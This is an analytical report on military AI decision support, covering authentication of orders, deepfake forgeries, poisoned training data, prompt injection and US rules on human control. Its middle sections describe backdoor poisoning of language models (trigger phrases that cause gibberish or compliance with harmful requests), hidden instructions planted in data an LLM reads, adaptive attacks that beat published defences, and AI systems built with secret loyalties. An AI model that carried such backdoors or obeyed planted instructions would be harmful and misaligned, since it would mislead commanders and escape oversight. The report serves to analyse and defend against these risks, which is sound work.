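Requiring approval from any two of three officers is better in both respects than relying on one. These invented figures depend on the officers' keys and judgements being independent. If all three keep their devices in the same safe, or all believe the same forged message, the chance of a false order rises back towards 1 per cent. A captain who always approves what the colonel has approved adds very little protection.

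In a call-back, the recipient contacts the supposed sender through a separate channel, using a number already on file rather than one from the message. This exposes even a perfect imitation of the commander's face and voice, because the call goes to the real commander. Coercion is harder to detect because a commander under threat can confirm the order, but an agreed duress word can help. In the invented case, if the battery needs 40 seconds to make the call, the duty commander's time to decide falls from 120 seconds to 80. For a strike that staff have planned overnight, the same delay hardly matters.

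The crew also needs to know what to do if nobody answers, because an enemy may have cut the line. The safe rule is not to fire if the order is for a strike on another country, but it may be to fire if a missile is heading towards the battery.

Public accounts of American nuclear procedure describe several such checks. The president identifies himself to the Pentagon with codes from a card. The Pentagon's command centre then sends a short coded message, which launch crews compare with sealed codes from a locked safe. Two officers must agree that the message is valid and turn their keys together, and normally a second launch centre must do the same before land-based missiles can launch.

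These precautions make it very hard for an outsider or a single officer to start a launch, but no code can check whether the president is fit to order one or should have done so. The two-person rule applies only to people below the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an American officer training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

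### The forgeries on record

Forged military orders are older than AI. In October 1943, German speakers in England began posing as Luftwaffe ground controllers over the radio and giving false instructions to German night-fighter crews. That deception required fluent speakers, but software can now imitate a particular person from recordings, and there are plenty of recordings of presidents and generals.

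The best-known modern example is a crude fake video of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling soldiers to lay down their arms. Hackers placed it on the website of a Ukrainian television channel on 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion. Ukrainian officials had warned of such a fake two weeks earlier, and Zelensky quickly posted his own video dismissing it. There is no good evidence that any unit surrendered because of it. The fake reached soldiers as television news and not through the chain of command, so a soldier who waited to hear from his own officers would have ignored it.

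The American think tank Brookings lists false orders from military leaders among the likely uses of deepfakes, but expects such tactics to fail often. In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026), which relays research by the monitoring company NewsGuard. The clips had about 130,000 views in two weeks, though the view count doesn't show how many people were persuaded. They were aimed more at public opinion than at troops.

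Most recent impersonations of officials have been attempts to get into someone's accounts. In June 2025, someone used an AI-generated voice to pose as the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio. TRT World's *Rubio impersonator said to have used AI to contact foreign ministers*, based on a diplomatic cable seen by Reuters, reports that the impersonator contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The State Department thought the aim was probably to gain access to information or accounts. The impersonator's Signal account used the display name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov", according to Observador's *Utilizou inteligência artificial para se fazer passar por Marco Rubio* (2025). The name looks official, but a display name doesn't verify who is using the account.

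Some impersonators don't need AI. Ynetnews' *Iranian agent impersonates Israel's US ambassador* describes WhatsApp messages that appeared to come from Ambassador Yechiel Leiter. The profile picture showed him with his son, who had died fighting in Gaza. People who replied received a link to a fake meeting page that stole their passwords. An Iranian agent had earlier posed as Israel's cabinet secretary.

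Fraud against companies is a closer parallel to a forged order, because the victims did what they were told. Kapko (2026), in *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*, reports that three men allegedly impersonated chief executives and lawyers to get accounting staff to wire large sums. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026) describes a case in which a cloned voice and a fake WhatsApp identity reportedly helped trigger transfers of $108 million from the bank Fideuram, of which about €36 million was still missing. The two reports may partly concern the same events, so the sums may overlap.

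Payment systems normally authenticate the employee who enters a transfer, and in these cases the employee was genuine. The forged instruction came earlier, in a conversation that no system checked. A headquarters could fail in the same way. Someone who can convince the duty commander that they are a general doesn't need a key, because the commander will sign the order for them. Call-backs are therefore needed wherever an officer acts on a superior's instruction, not only at the battery.

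No automated system carried out a forged military order in any of these cases, and there appears to be no public case in which one did. This is only slightly reassuring, because an armed force that suffered such an attack would have good reasons to keep it secret. There has also been little opportunity for it to happen, since few forces are known to let software execute orders to attack without a person.

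### The NATO deepfake exercise

An experiment with NATO planners in late 2025 is sometimes presented as evidence that officers will obey a deepfake. The main account of it, *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*, is by Rauschenbach, who runs Reality Defender's public-sector business. The company sells deepfake detection and made the fakes for the exercise.

Experienced operational planners received detailed, verified reports that there was no imminent threat, along with hostile AI material that included a fabricated news video. According to Rauschenbach, they repeatedly ignored the accurate reports in favour of the video and ordered military action against a fictional region. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness* repeats the company's account and adds no independent check.

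The video was false evidence, not a forged order. The planners' identities were not in doubt and they had the authority to act within the exercise, so a signature on their order would have been valid. The exercise therefore has more to do with what commanders believe than with whether a battery can verify that an order came from its commander.

It is also hard to tell how strong this evidence is, because the company does not say how many planners took part, how many of them the video convinced, or how long they had to decide. It also describes no comparison group that had the same reports without the video, so some planners might have ordered action anyway. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Advancing Innovation* (2025) describes the programme as one of "rapid experimentation and demonstration", which could mean something much looser than a controlled trial.

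People in exercises also tend to treat whatever the organisers show them as part of the story. A planner who sees a news broadcast about an attack may assume that the organisers want a response to it. According to Biometric Update, the participants' task was to tell good AI from bad, which would make the result more alarming, but this is not clear from the company's own post. In a better test, the organisers would show the video to a random half of the planners, tell all of them that some material might be false, and publish the numbers.

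Rauschenbach concludes that forces need automated deepfake detection at every level of command. Detection could be useful for news footage, which has no signature to check, but it is a poor substitute for authenticating orders. A detector has to keep up with each new generation of fakes, whereas a battery that accepts only signed orders can reject an unsigned video without determining whether it is real. Detectors also miss genuine footage with a false date.

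In *The Deep Fakes Are Coming*, an essay in the US Army War College's forum War Room, Major Matthew Fecteau, an information operations officer, warns about forged video calls. He imagines a hacked conference in which a fake commander gives the orders, but reports no actual case. A rule that nobody acts on a video call until a signed order arrives would defeat the fake, but staff would have to follow it even in a busy headquarters where commanders like to talk first and send the paperwork later.

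Fear of fakes can also make people doubt a real commander. War Room notes that in Gabon the mere accusation that a video was a deepfake helped cause unrest. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reports officials' concern that the information environment has already become less transparent and that AI will make it worse. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US special operations forces, said that his staff had encountered AI-made pranks, according to InternetUA's *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Tucker's article. An officer who has learned to distrust familiar voices may hesitate over a genuine order to stop firing, and authentication gives that officer a reason to believe it.

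### Replacing the person who receives the order

Software is better than people at some parts of authentication. It can check every signature equally thoroughly at any hour, and a senior officer cannot pressure it into skipping the check. The accountants in the fraud cases might have been safer with a payment system that refused any transfer without a second signature, however urgent the caller sounded.

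But a human crew can also react to things nobody listed in advance. Suppose order 41 is authentic and current, but track 7 has just turned away from the base. The crew may call headquarters and learn that the commander has not seen the turn. An engineer can program that check, but it is much harder to program the suspicion an officer feels when a commander she has known for years uses an odd phrase or orders something that makes no sense after the morning's briefing. If software fires as soon as it verifies the signature, nobody has time to become suspicious.

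People can also refuse an authentic order. At My Lai in Vietnam in March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers. The soldiers could hear their own officer, so they had no doubt who was giving the orders. Some obeyed him and others refused to shoot. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and got the villagers out. Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse a plainly criminal order, but a signature check would not have detected that this one was criminal.

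Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply this to politics in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought. So far, anyone trying to seize power has needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, who can stop the attempt by refusing. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, for example, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building. If obedient AI systems did the work of those soldiers, a head of state or a small group could order an illegal seizure of power, and nobody would be there to refuse. The orders might be authentic, and better cryptography would make them more dependable.

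The report also warns of secret loyalties, where someone with access to a system's development makes it serve them while it appears to serve the state. Such a system might accept orders that should fail every test in the first table. The report's proposed remedies include building AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and preventing any small group from directing them on its own.

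Human refusal is a less reliable safeguard than this argument might imply. Most of the soldiers at My Lai did not intervene, and many coups have succeeded because troops did as they were told. Officers have also started many coups, and software that obeyed only the lawful government would make that harder. The value of the safeguard depends on how often people refuse when refusal decides the outcome, and refusal by a few units may be enough, as in Moscow. Replacing every unit with copies of one program would remove that possibility, since the copies would probably all obey or all refuse.

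Software that can refuse orders might reject a lawful one in the middle of an attack because it has misread the target. Whoever writes its rules would also gain a kind of veto over the armed forces, even if they are unelected engineers at a software company. In some crises, the law itself is in dispute. For example, two people might claim to be president after a contested election, and no program can settle that by checking who holds the codes.

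Having software hold certain orders for a second approval seems more practical than having it judge the law in general. A force could list in advance the kinds of order that software may never carry out on one signature, such as orders to use weapons inside the country or against a type of target that no existing plan includes. The software would then wait for approval from a second person whom the first signer cannot dismiss on the spot. The rule would hardly affect missile defence, because orders to intercept incoming missiles would not be on the list. Somebody planning a coup would try to have the rule removed, so changing the list should require at least as many signatures as the orders on it.

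## How false data and hidden instructions can distort recommendations

The northern battery's signature check would catch a forged order 41, but it would accept a genuine order that the duty commander gave because of false information on the screen. An enemy who wants the battery to hit the wrong place may therefore find it easier to plant false data where the headquarters' software will read it than to steal a signing key.

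### From a planted report to a genuine order

Suppose the headquarters is still searching for the launcher that fired the cruise missile. The enemy posts a message on a local news channel saying that soldiers have hidden the launcher in a cold store, which contains only fish.

| Time | What happens | What could stop the report |
|---|---|---|
| 20.00 | Three websites copy the message | An analyst asks who saw the launcher and finds nobody |
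| 21.00 | An LLM condenses 400 reports into one page, including the line "Several sources place a launcher in the cold store" | The line links to its sources, and the analyst sees the same wording four times |
| 21.30 | Fusion software counts four sightings and shows 86 per cent confidence; a satellite photograph shows a lorry outside | The analyst asks whether the photograph would look any different if the report were false |
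| 22.00 | Ranking software puts the cold store third on the target list | The targeting officer asks for evidence that doesn't depend on the message |
| 22.20 | The commander approves a strike | The commander sends a drone to look first |
| 22.25 | The battery receives the signed order | Authentication cannot help, because the order is genuine |

The first two checks take a few minutes and no special skill, but an analyst has to look at the original message, and by 22.00 the phrase "several sources" has replaced it. The photograph makes matters worse because it seems to support the report. Lorries visit a cold store every day, so the photograph is just as consistent with a false report as with a true one.

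Something similar happened to American forces in spring 2026, without any enemy deception. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes an intelligence report claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays that an analyst at Special Operations Command had entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation.

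The account comes from anonymous sources (AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* cites four), and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. If it is accurate, a false statement on one analyst's screen nearly led to a confrontation with China, partly because it reached readers in a format they were used to trusting. An enemy trying to cause such an error would also have to get the falsehood into the data. The account also shows that a late check can work, though this one came very late.

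### One message, four sightings

The 86 per cent in the invented case comes from counting one message four times. Suppose that, before the message appeared, the chance that the launcher was in that cold store was 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that such a report is five times as likely to appear if the launcher is there as if it isn't. If L is that ratio and n is the number of independent reports, then

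odds afterwards = odds before × Lⁿ

| How the staff treat the reports | Odds afterwards | Chance that the launcher is there |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent sightings | 625 to 99 | 86% |
| One sighting and three copies | 5 to 99 | 5% |
| One message that the enemy would have posted in any case | 1 to 99 | 1% |

Several tools that read the same database can appear to confirm a false report independently. This can happen even when every tool works as designed. If a false message places a launcher in a cold store, the summary, the map and the target list will all show it there, and a commander who asks a chat program for a second opinion will get an answer based on the same message. Somebody may also file the summary as a new report, so that a later search returns both it and the original message.

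People made this mistake long before LLMs. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories relied largely on one informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making the story up. But the internet makes false claims easy to copy, and software can collect the copies faster than an analyst can compare them. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes research on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that has tried to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda. Popular chatbots have cited domains linked to the network, which shows that planted material can reach an LLM's answers, but not that any military analyst has acted on it.

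### Four ways to feed a system false data

ARI, an American policy group, argued in April 2026 that adversaries can exploit an opponent's reliance on autonomy. Militaries have long used decoys and false positions in war, but the public evidence on data poisoning and prompt injection comes from laboratories and civilian products.

| Route | What the enemy alters | What a reviewer might notice | Where it has worked |
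|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive objects and signals | The scene in front of a sensor, or an image of it | A launcher that never moves or gives off no heat | War and military tests |
| False navigation data | The position or time in a record | A ship that jumps, or two sources that disagree about where it is | War and civilian shipping, but no known public case in decision-support software |
| Data poisoning | The examples from which a model learns | Probably nothing until a trigger appears | Laboratory experiments |
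| Prompt injection | Text that an LLM reads while it works | A strange conclusion, or nothing if the effect is an omission | Laboratory experiments and civilian products |

### Decoys and false positions

A decoy does not alter the sensor or its data, so a digital signature from the camera would confirm that a photograph of a wooden launcher is genuine without revealing that the launcher is fake.

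In the 1950s, the United States built an air-defence network around the largest computers of the day. Edward Geist, a RAND analyst, told Coda Story in 2023 that tests showed most Soviet bombers could have got through, often because basic decoys fooled the system. In August 2022, Ukrainian officials told *The Washington Post* that wooden copies of HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Neither example shows whether modern image recognisers are easier to fool than people.

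Geist thinks that AI will favour the deceiver, who can use the methods behind recognition systems to produce better fakes. Detecting those fakes is a much harder problem, which requires reasoning under uncertainty. The scholar James Johnson points out that AI can also compare many datasets to help expose manipulation. Which side gains more probably depends on the sensors. For example, a heat camera could reveal that a wooden decoy launcher never gives off engine heat, whereas a second photograph of it would add little information.

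An enemy could also fake the image itself. Coda Story mentions scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory who, for research, made satellite images showing vegetation that did not exist. To use such an image against the headquarters, an enemy would have to get it into one of the feeds, which should be hard with a military satellite and much easier with social media pictures.

False navigation data makes something appear to be in the wrong place or at the wrong time. A satellite navigation receiver measures its distance from each satellite by timing a radio signal. The signal travels about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a tiny timing error causes a large position error. In 2013, University of Texas researchers, with the owner's permission, used false GPS signals to push a yacht off course in the Mediterranean while its instruments showed it on course. Encrypted military signals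 are much harder to imitate.

A headquarters takes in positions that civilian ships and aircraft broadcast without authentication. In June 2021, ship-tracking websites showed a British destroyer, HMS Defender, and a Dutch frigate sailing towards the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Webcams showed both ships in port in Odesa, about 300 kilometres away. Nobody has publicly proved who faked the tracks. Software that used only the tracking data would have reported a provocation that never happened. Checking the data against the webcams could have triggered an alert. Smaller errors could be harder to spot. For example, if a genuine photograph of a launcher is tagged with a position 300 metres off, fusion software may link it to a nearby building.

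### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning changes what a model learns before anyone uses it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numerical weights inside a model). They added documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish to the ordinary training texts. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250. The successfully poisoned models wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish.

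Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. In the largest model in the study, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words and parts of words), or 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion used in training. The study tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, so it cannot establish ExecutiveGov's conclusion that 250 documents can create a hidden weakness in a model of any size.

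A model that misidentified one type of vehicle only after a certain phrase would be far more dangerous than one that produced gibberish, which a reviewer would notice at once. Souly and colleagues did not test anything so subtle, but they did try a more harmful behaviour during fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a job. They taught a version of Llama to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Fine-tuning may be the more relevant risk for an armed force, because the force may adapt a commercial model with its own documents and pay contractors to prepare them.

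Researchers don't know how long such hidden behaviours would last in a finished product. In one of the experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect, and the researchers did not put their models through the full safety training a company would use. Rosen and Anderson-Samways are more worried, citing research suggesting that hidden behaviours can survive safety measures and imagining a system that passes its tests and then targets allied forces. Souly and colleagues call the earlier findings on persistence inconclusive, which is a good reason to test Maven for hidden behaviours without assuming it has them.

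### Why an LLM may obey what it reads

An LLM receives its instructions and its data in one stream of text. The headquarters' software might send it "Summarise these reports", followed by the reports, and the model uses all of that text to predict what should come next. If one report contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the civilian example of a CV with hidden text telling recruitment software to approve the candidate.

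Databases once had a similar flaw. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. LLMs have no such separation. Developers can train a model to prioritize its real instructions, or put markers around the data, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed. David C thinks nobody may ever fix the problem completely.

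Intelligence work is unusually exposed to false data and hidden instructions because reading what the enemy writes is part of the job. A company can sometimes keep strangers' text away from its software, but an intelligence staff wants its software to read intercepted messages and captured documents.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) examines a close civilian parallel, in which an LLM helps a company's security staff by reading records of network traffic. The attacker has no password and can only send traffic to the company's public servers, but some of that traffic ends up in the records. The attacker wants the model to label an intrusion harmless, leave it out of a summary or recommend doing nothing. The model has no power to act, but the attack could still delay the staff who do. In the invented headquarters, the equivalent would be a summary that left out troops gathering at a river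 crossing. The duty commander would probably not notice the omission, because nothing in the summary would indicate that something was missing.

*Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (2025) warns that the effects of one prompt injection could spread through models that allied forces share. There appears to be no public case of a successful injection against a military system.

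### How far the defences against injection hold

Many published defences did well because their designers tested them against a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) attacked 12 defences in this adaptive way and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. The original papers on most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks beat each of eight defences more than half the time.

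*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones. On a small model, the strongest fixed attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time, averaged over the defences, and the strongest adaptive attacks 41.8 per cent. On a second model the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. Some defences that had looked best against fixed attacks let through as many as half of the adaptive ones.

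*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, in which the attacker tried to extract secrets from a model. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging, but code can search for a secret because its text is known in advance. Nobody knows beforehand which target is false, so a filter cannot search for false targets in the same way.

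The success rates may overstate the danger to a classified network, where an outsider normally cannot see how each attempt turned out. But an enemy could practise on commercial models, and a former senior American official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily fundamentally different. The enemy can also try many times. If a defence stopped 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt were independent, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 planted documents would get through.

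### Protecting the data on its way to the commander

The most useful record of a report's origin would name the observer, the time of the observation and any earlier reports it draws on. Fusion software could then trace all four sightings in the invented case to one message and show 5 per cent instead of 86. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that lasting defences rely on features an attacker cannot easily change, such as where a text came from. Attackers can sometimes fake the origin too, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) includes forged labels of origin among the attacks that it says researchers should test. Even a correct label shows only who sent a message, not whether the sender was telling the truth.

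Intelligence agencies often hide their informants' identities from the staff who use the reports, so two reports from one person can look independent. Giving each informant a permanent number would show staff when reports share a source, without revealing the informant's name.

An independent source helps here for the same reason as in missile warning, provided the enemy would have to deceive it separately. A drone over the cold store meets that condition, unlike a fourth website. A second LLM is a weak check if it reads the same message, and different models can share a weakness. In the tests with secrets, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret under their default safety settings, though Claude took longer.

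To counter prompt injection, David C recommends limiting what the software can do instead of relying on blocking every malicious instruction. He repeats the rule that when an LLM processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. An LLM that reads captured documents would then have no privileges in the headquarters, because an enemy has none. It could not send a drone, edit the target database or write to the battery. A separate program would do those things, and the LLM could pass it only a place, a time and a type of object from a fixed list, so that it could not pass on text that another model might obey.

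Designs like this look much stronger than training a model to resist attacks. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* warns that researchers do not yet know whether limits outside the model will withstand attackers who know the rules and adapt to them. These limits also mainly stop attacks that need the software to act. The fixed list can still give the address of the wrong cold store to a commander, who has all the permissions that the LLM lacks. Ordinary code could also reject any target on a no-strike list, whatever the LLM recommended, but this works only if the list is right, and at Minab the database was reportedly wrong.

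Adversarial testing should therefore include the people who use the system. Exercises that plant known errors to test reviewers could also start with a false report, to show which check, if any, stops it. The testers should be free to adapt, since a fixed set of planted reports would repeat the mistake of the early defence studies. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to pay for more testing and for automated tools that find and fix such weaknesses. Logs also help, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones can give a warning. David C is sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always reword an instruction.

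Checks have drawbacks besides the time they take. Sharon Weiner, a professor of international relations, told Coda Story that officials who assume their adversary would fake the data can end up distrusting a correct assessment. Staff who had just been fooled by the cold store might dismiss a true report the next night. Waiting for the drone also gives a real launcher time to drive away. When the target is a building that may be full of civilians, the delay is usually worth it.

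## What the rules on human control require

If the hypothetical headquarters fires at a target labelled "probable cruise missile, 87 per cent" and destroys an airliner, investigators will find the duty commander's approval in the log. They will have to decide whether that approval amounted to human control, and whether any rule required the armed force to give the commander more than a way to approve the strike. The answers depend on how they define control and on whether the ranking software counts as part of a weapon.

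### Four accounts of human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013 and called for such control over every individual attack. It also wanted operators to know why a system had suggested a particular target, a much stronger requirement than a right to approve the target. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) defines the weapons that campaigners want to ban by the absence of such control. The coalition Stop Killer Robots would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

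The Red Cross argues that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what, when or where it will strike, and can hardly weigh the danger to civilians without knowing this. It therefore wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact account with two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The duty commander wants to protect the base without killing airline passengers. If the software would print "87 per cent" whether or not the object had a flight plan on file, it does not track that reason, even though the commander pressed the button. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing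 or using the system understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

This account suits decision support well because it applies to the software, the staff and the organisation together. A system could pass without an operator, and having one would not be enough if that person approved everything. Engineers can also test part of the account by rerunning recorded cases with one fact changed. But it does not settle whose reasons matter when a general wants speed and a legal adviser wants another photograph. Tracing can also become a formality if an organisation only names somebody as responsible.

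The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the American standard as "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have long preferred "judgment" to "control" because a pilot who launches a homing missile exercises judgement without controlling its flight. They also argue, reasonably, that the right level differs between a missile-defence battery and a strike on a house. But the directive doesn't define "appropriate", so two officers could disagree about whether the same headquarters complies.

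Critics also complain that "meaningful" is vague in the phrase "meaningful human control". The vagueness has helped diplomats, since governments with opposed aims could all support the phrase, but it gives testers nothing to measure. A testable rule might require that reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors planted in an exercise, see the options the software dropped, and have at least six minutes to assess any planned strike that could kill civilians. None of the main public rules appears to contain figures like these.

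| Rule, as of December 2026 | Does it bind? | Does it cover AI-DSS? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Yes, all parties to a conflict | Yes, through the people who use them |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within the Pentagon | Only as part of a weapon system |
| Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets | Weakly: they are in a memo, not an instruction | Yes |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Yes, within the Pentagon | Yes, but mainly to speed up their use |
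| US presidential memorandum, June 2026 | Yes, on federal agencies, though nobody can sue under it | Yes |
| US defence authorisation act for 2026 | Yes, but on this subject it mainly requires reports | Hardly |
| Political Declaration on military AI | No | Yes |
| UN convention on conventional weapons | It has no rule on autonomy yet | No |
| Nuclear pledges | No | Some of them |

### What the American directive requires

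Directive 3000.09 sets conditions for building and using autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It bans no particular weapon, as Breaking Defense noted when the Pentagon revised it in 2023. Operators must have a display that a trained person can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The display should make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. Such a display might have prevented the shootdown of the Navy F-18 in 2003, when an order to make launchers ready had the effect of an order to fire.

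The directive also requires data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain, realistic tests against an adaptive enemy, and AI that is resilient to spoofing. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended, it must stop or request input from the operator.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. A substantial change to a reviewed weapon's algorithms or targets requires a new approval. That requirement is sensible because software changes between versions, but the exceptions are large. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks need no senior review if they fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.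 The northern battery guards an airbase, so in automatic mode it would probably fall under the first exception, though the rules on testing, displays and training would still apply.

### Does decision support escape the rules?

The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, but this leaves out less targeting software than critics suggest. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes functions that identify potential targets, alert an operator to them and rank them, as long as the operator still decides which to engage. The directive therefore covers ranking software built into a launcher's control system, but probably not the same program on a planner's computer with no connection to any weapon.

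Whether the rules on human control cover targeting software depends largely on whether the software counts as part of a weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons plus the related equipment, personnel and services needed for self-sufficiency. A lawyer could argue that a battery which receives all its targets from the headquarters' software isn't self-sufficient without it. Another could reply that the battery has its own radar and that the software serves a hundred other units. No public ruling appears to settle the question for Maven.

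CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right and changing the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon to match. Just Security favors tighter definitions over a new scheme, because officials and commentators already use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" as if they meant the same thing.

Including targeting software in the rules would add less work than it might seem. Semi-autonomous systems are exempt from the senior review, so the Pentagon would mostly have to apply the rules on testing, displays and training. Maven is a harder case because it also handles fuel deliveries and budgets, which nobody wants to regulate as weapons. The Pentagon could apply the rules only to functions that nominate targets, rank them or pair them with weapons.

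The directive protects the operator's decision to select a target. But even if the directive covered decision support software, it wouldn't require the display to show the targets that the software discarded.

Other American rules cover decision support, but they are weak. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI, under which relevant staff should understand its AI and be able to deactivate it, and a 2021 memo added six "Responsible AI" tenets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed one official from each of ten projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether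 anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these gaps are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Most of the teams had also taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. The evidence of a staffing shortage is stronger. The division that teaches the guidelines had authority to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

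Civilian law doesn't fill the gap either. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and mentions automation bias, but it excludes systems used only for military purposes.

### New American orders in 2026

In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, aiming to turn it into "an 'AI-first' warfighting force". He told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, and he treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. The strategy adds little to what a reviewer can see or refuse.

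In June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. No revised text appears to be public, so this section assesses the 2023 version.

Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a hasty revision, especially one that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. An annual review also has merit, since a directive from January 2023 could hardly have anticipated LLM agents that plan strikes.

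The memorandum also replaced President Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 and its "associated guidance". That guidance came closer than the directive to setting a rule for decision support. It required agencies to train staff not to rely too heavily on AI in high-impact uses, and it prohibited removing a person from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the American privacy group EPIC dismisses the new text's references to constitutional rights as lip service.

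The White House memorandum requires controllable AI, meaning that people can monitor a system and correct it. It also orders training on AI's limits, standard testing methods and a new policy for governing AI in national security systems. Suppliers must not materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule covers decision support and could prevent a supplier from changing a detection threshold unannounced, but someone in the government would still have to tell the analyst about any approved change.

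Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify it of changes to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, and the act for 2026 also requires notice of waivers. These duties are binding, and Congress would learn through them that a review had not taken place, but they don't require the Pentagon to carry one out.

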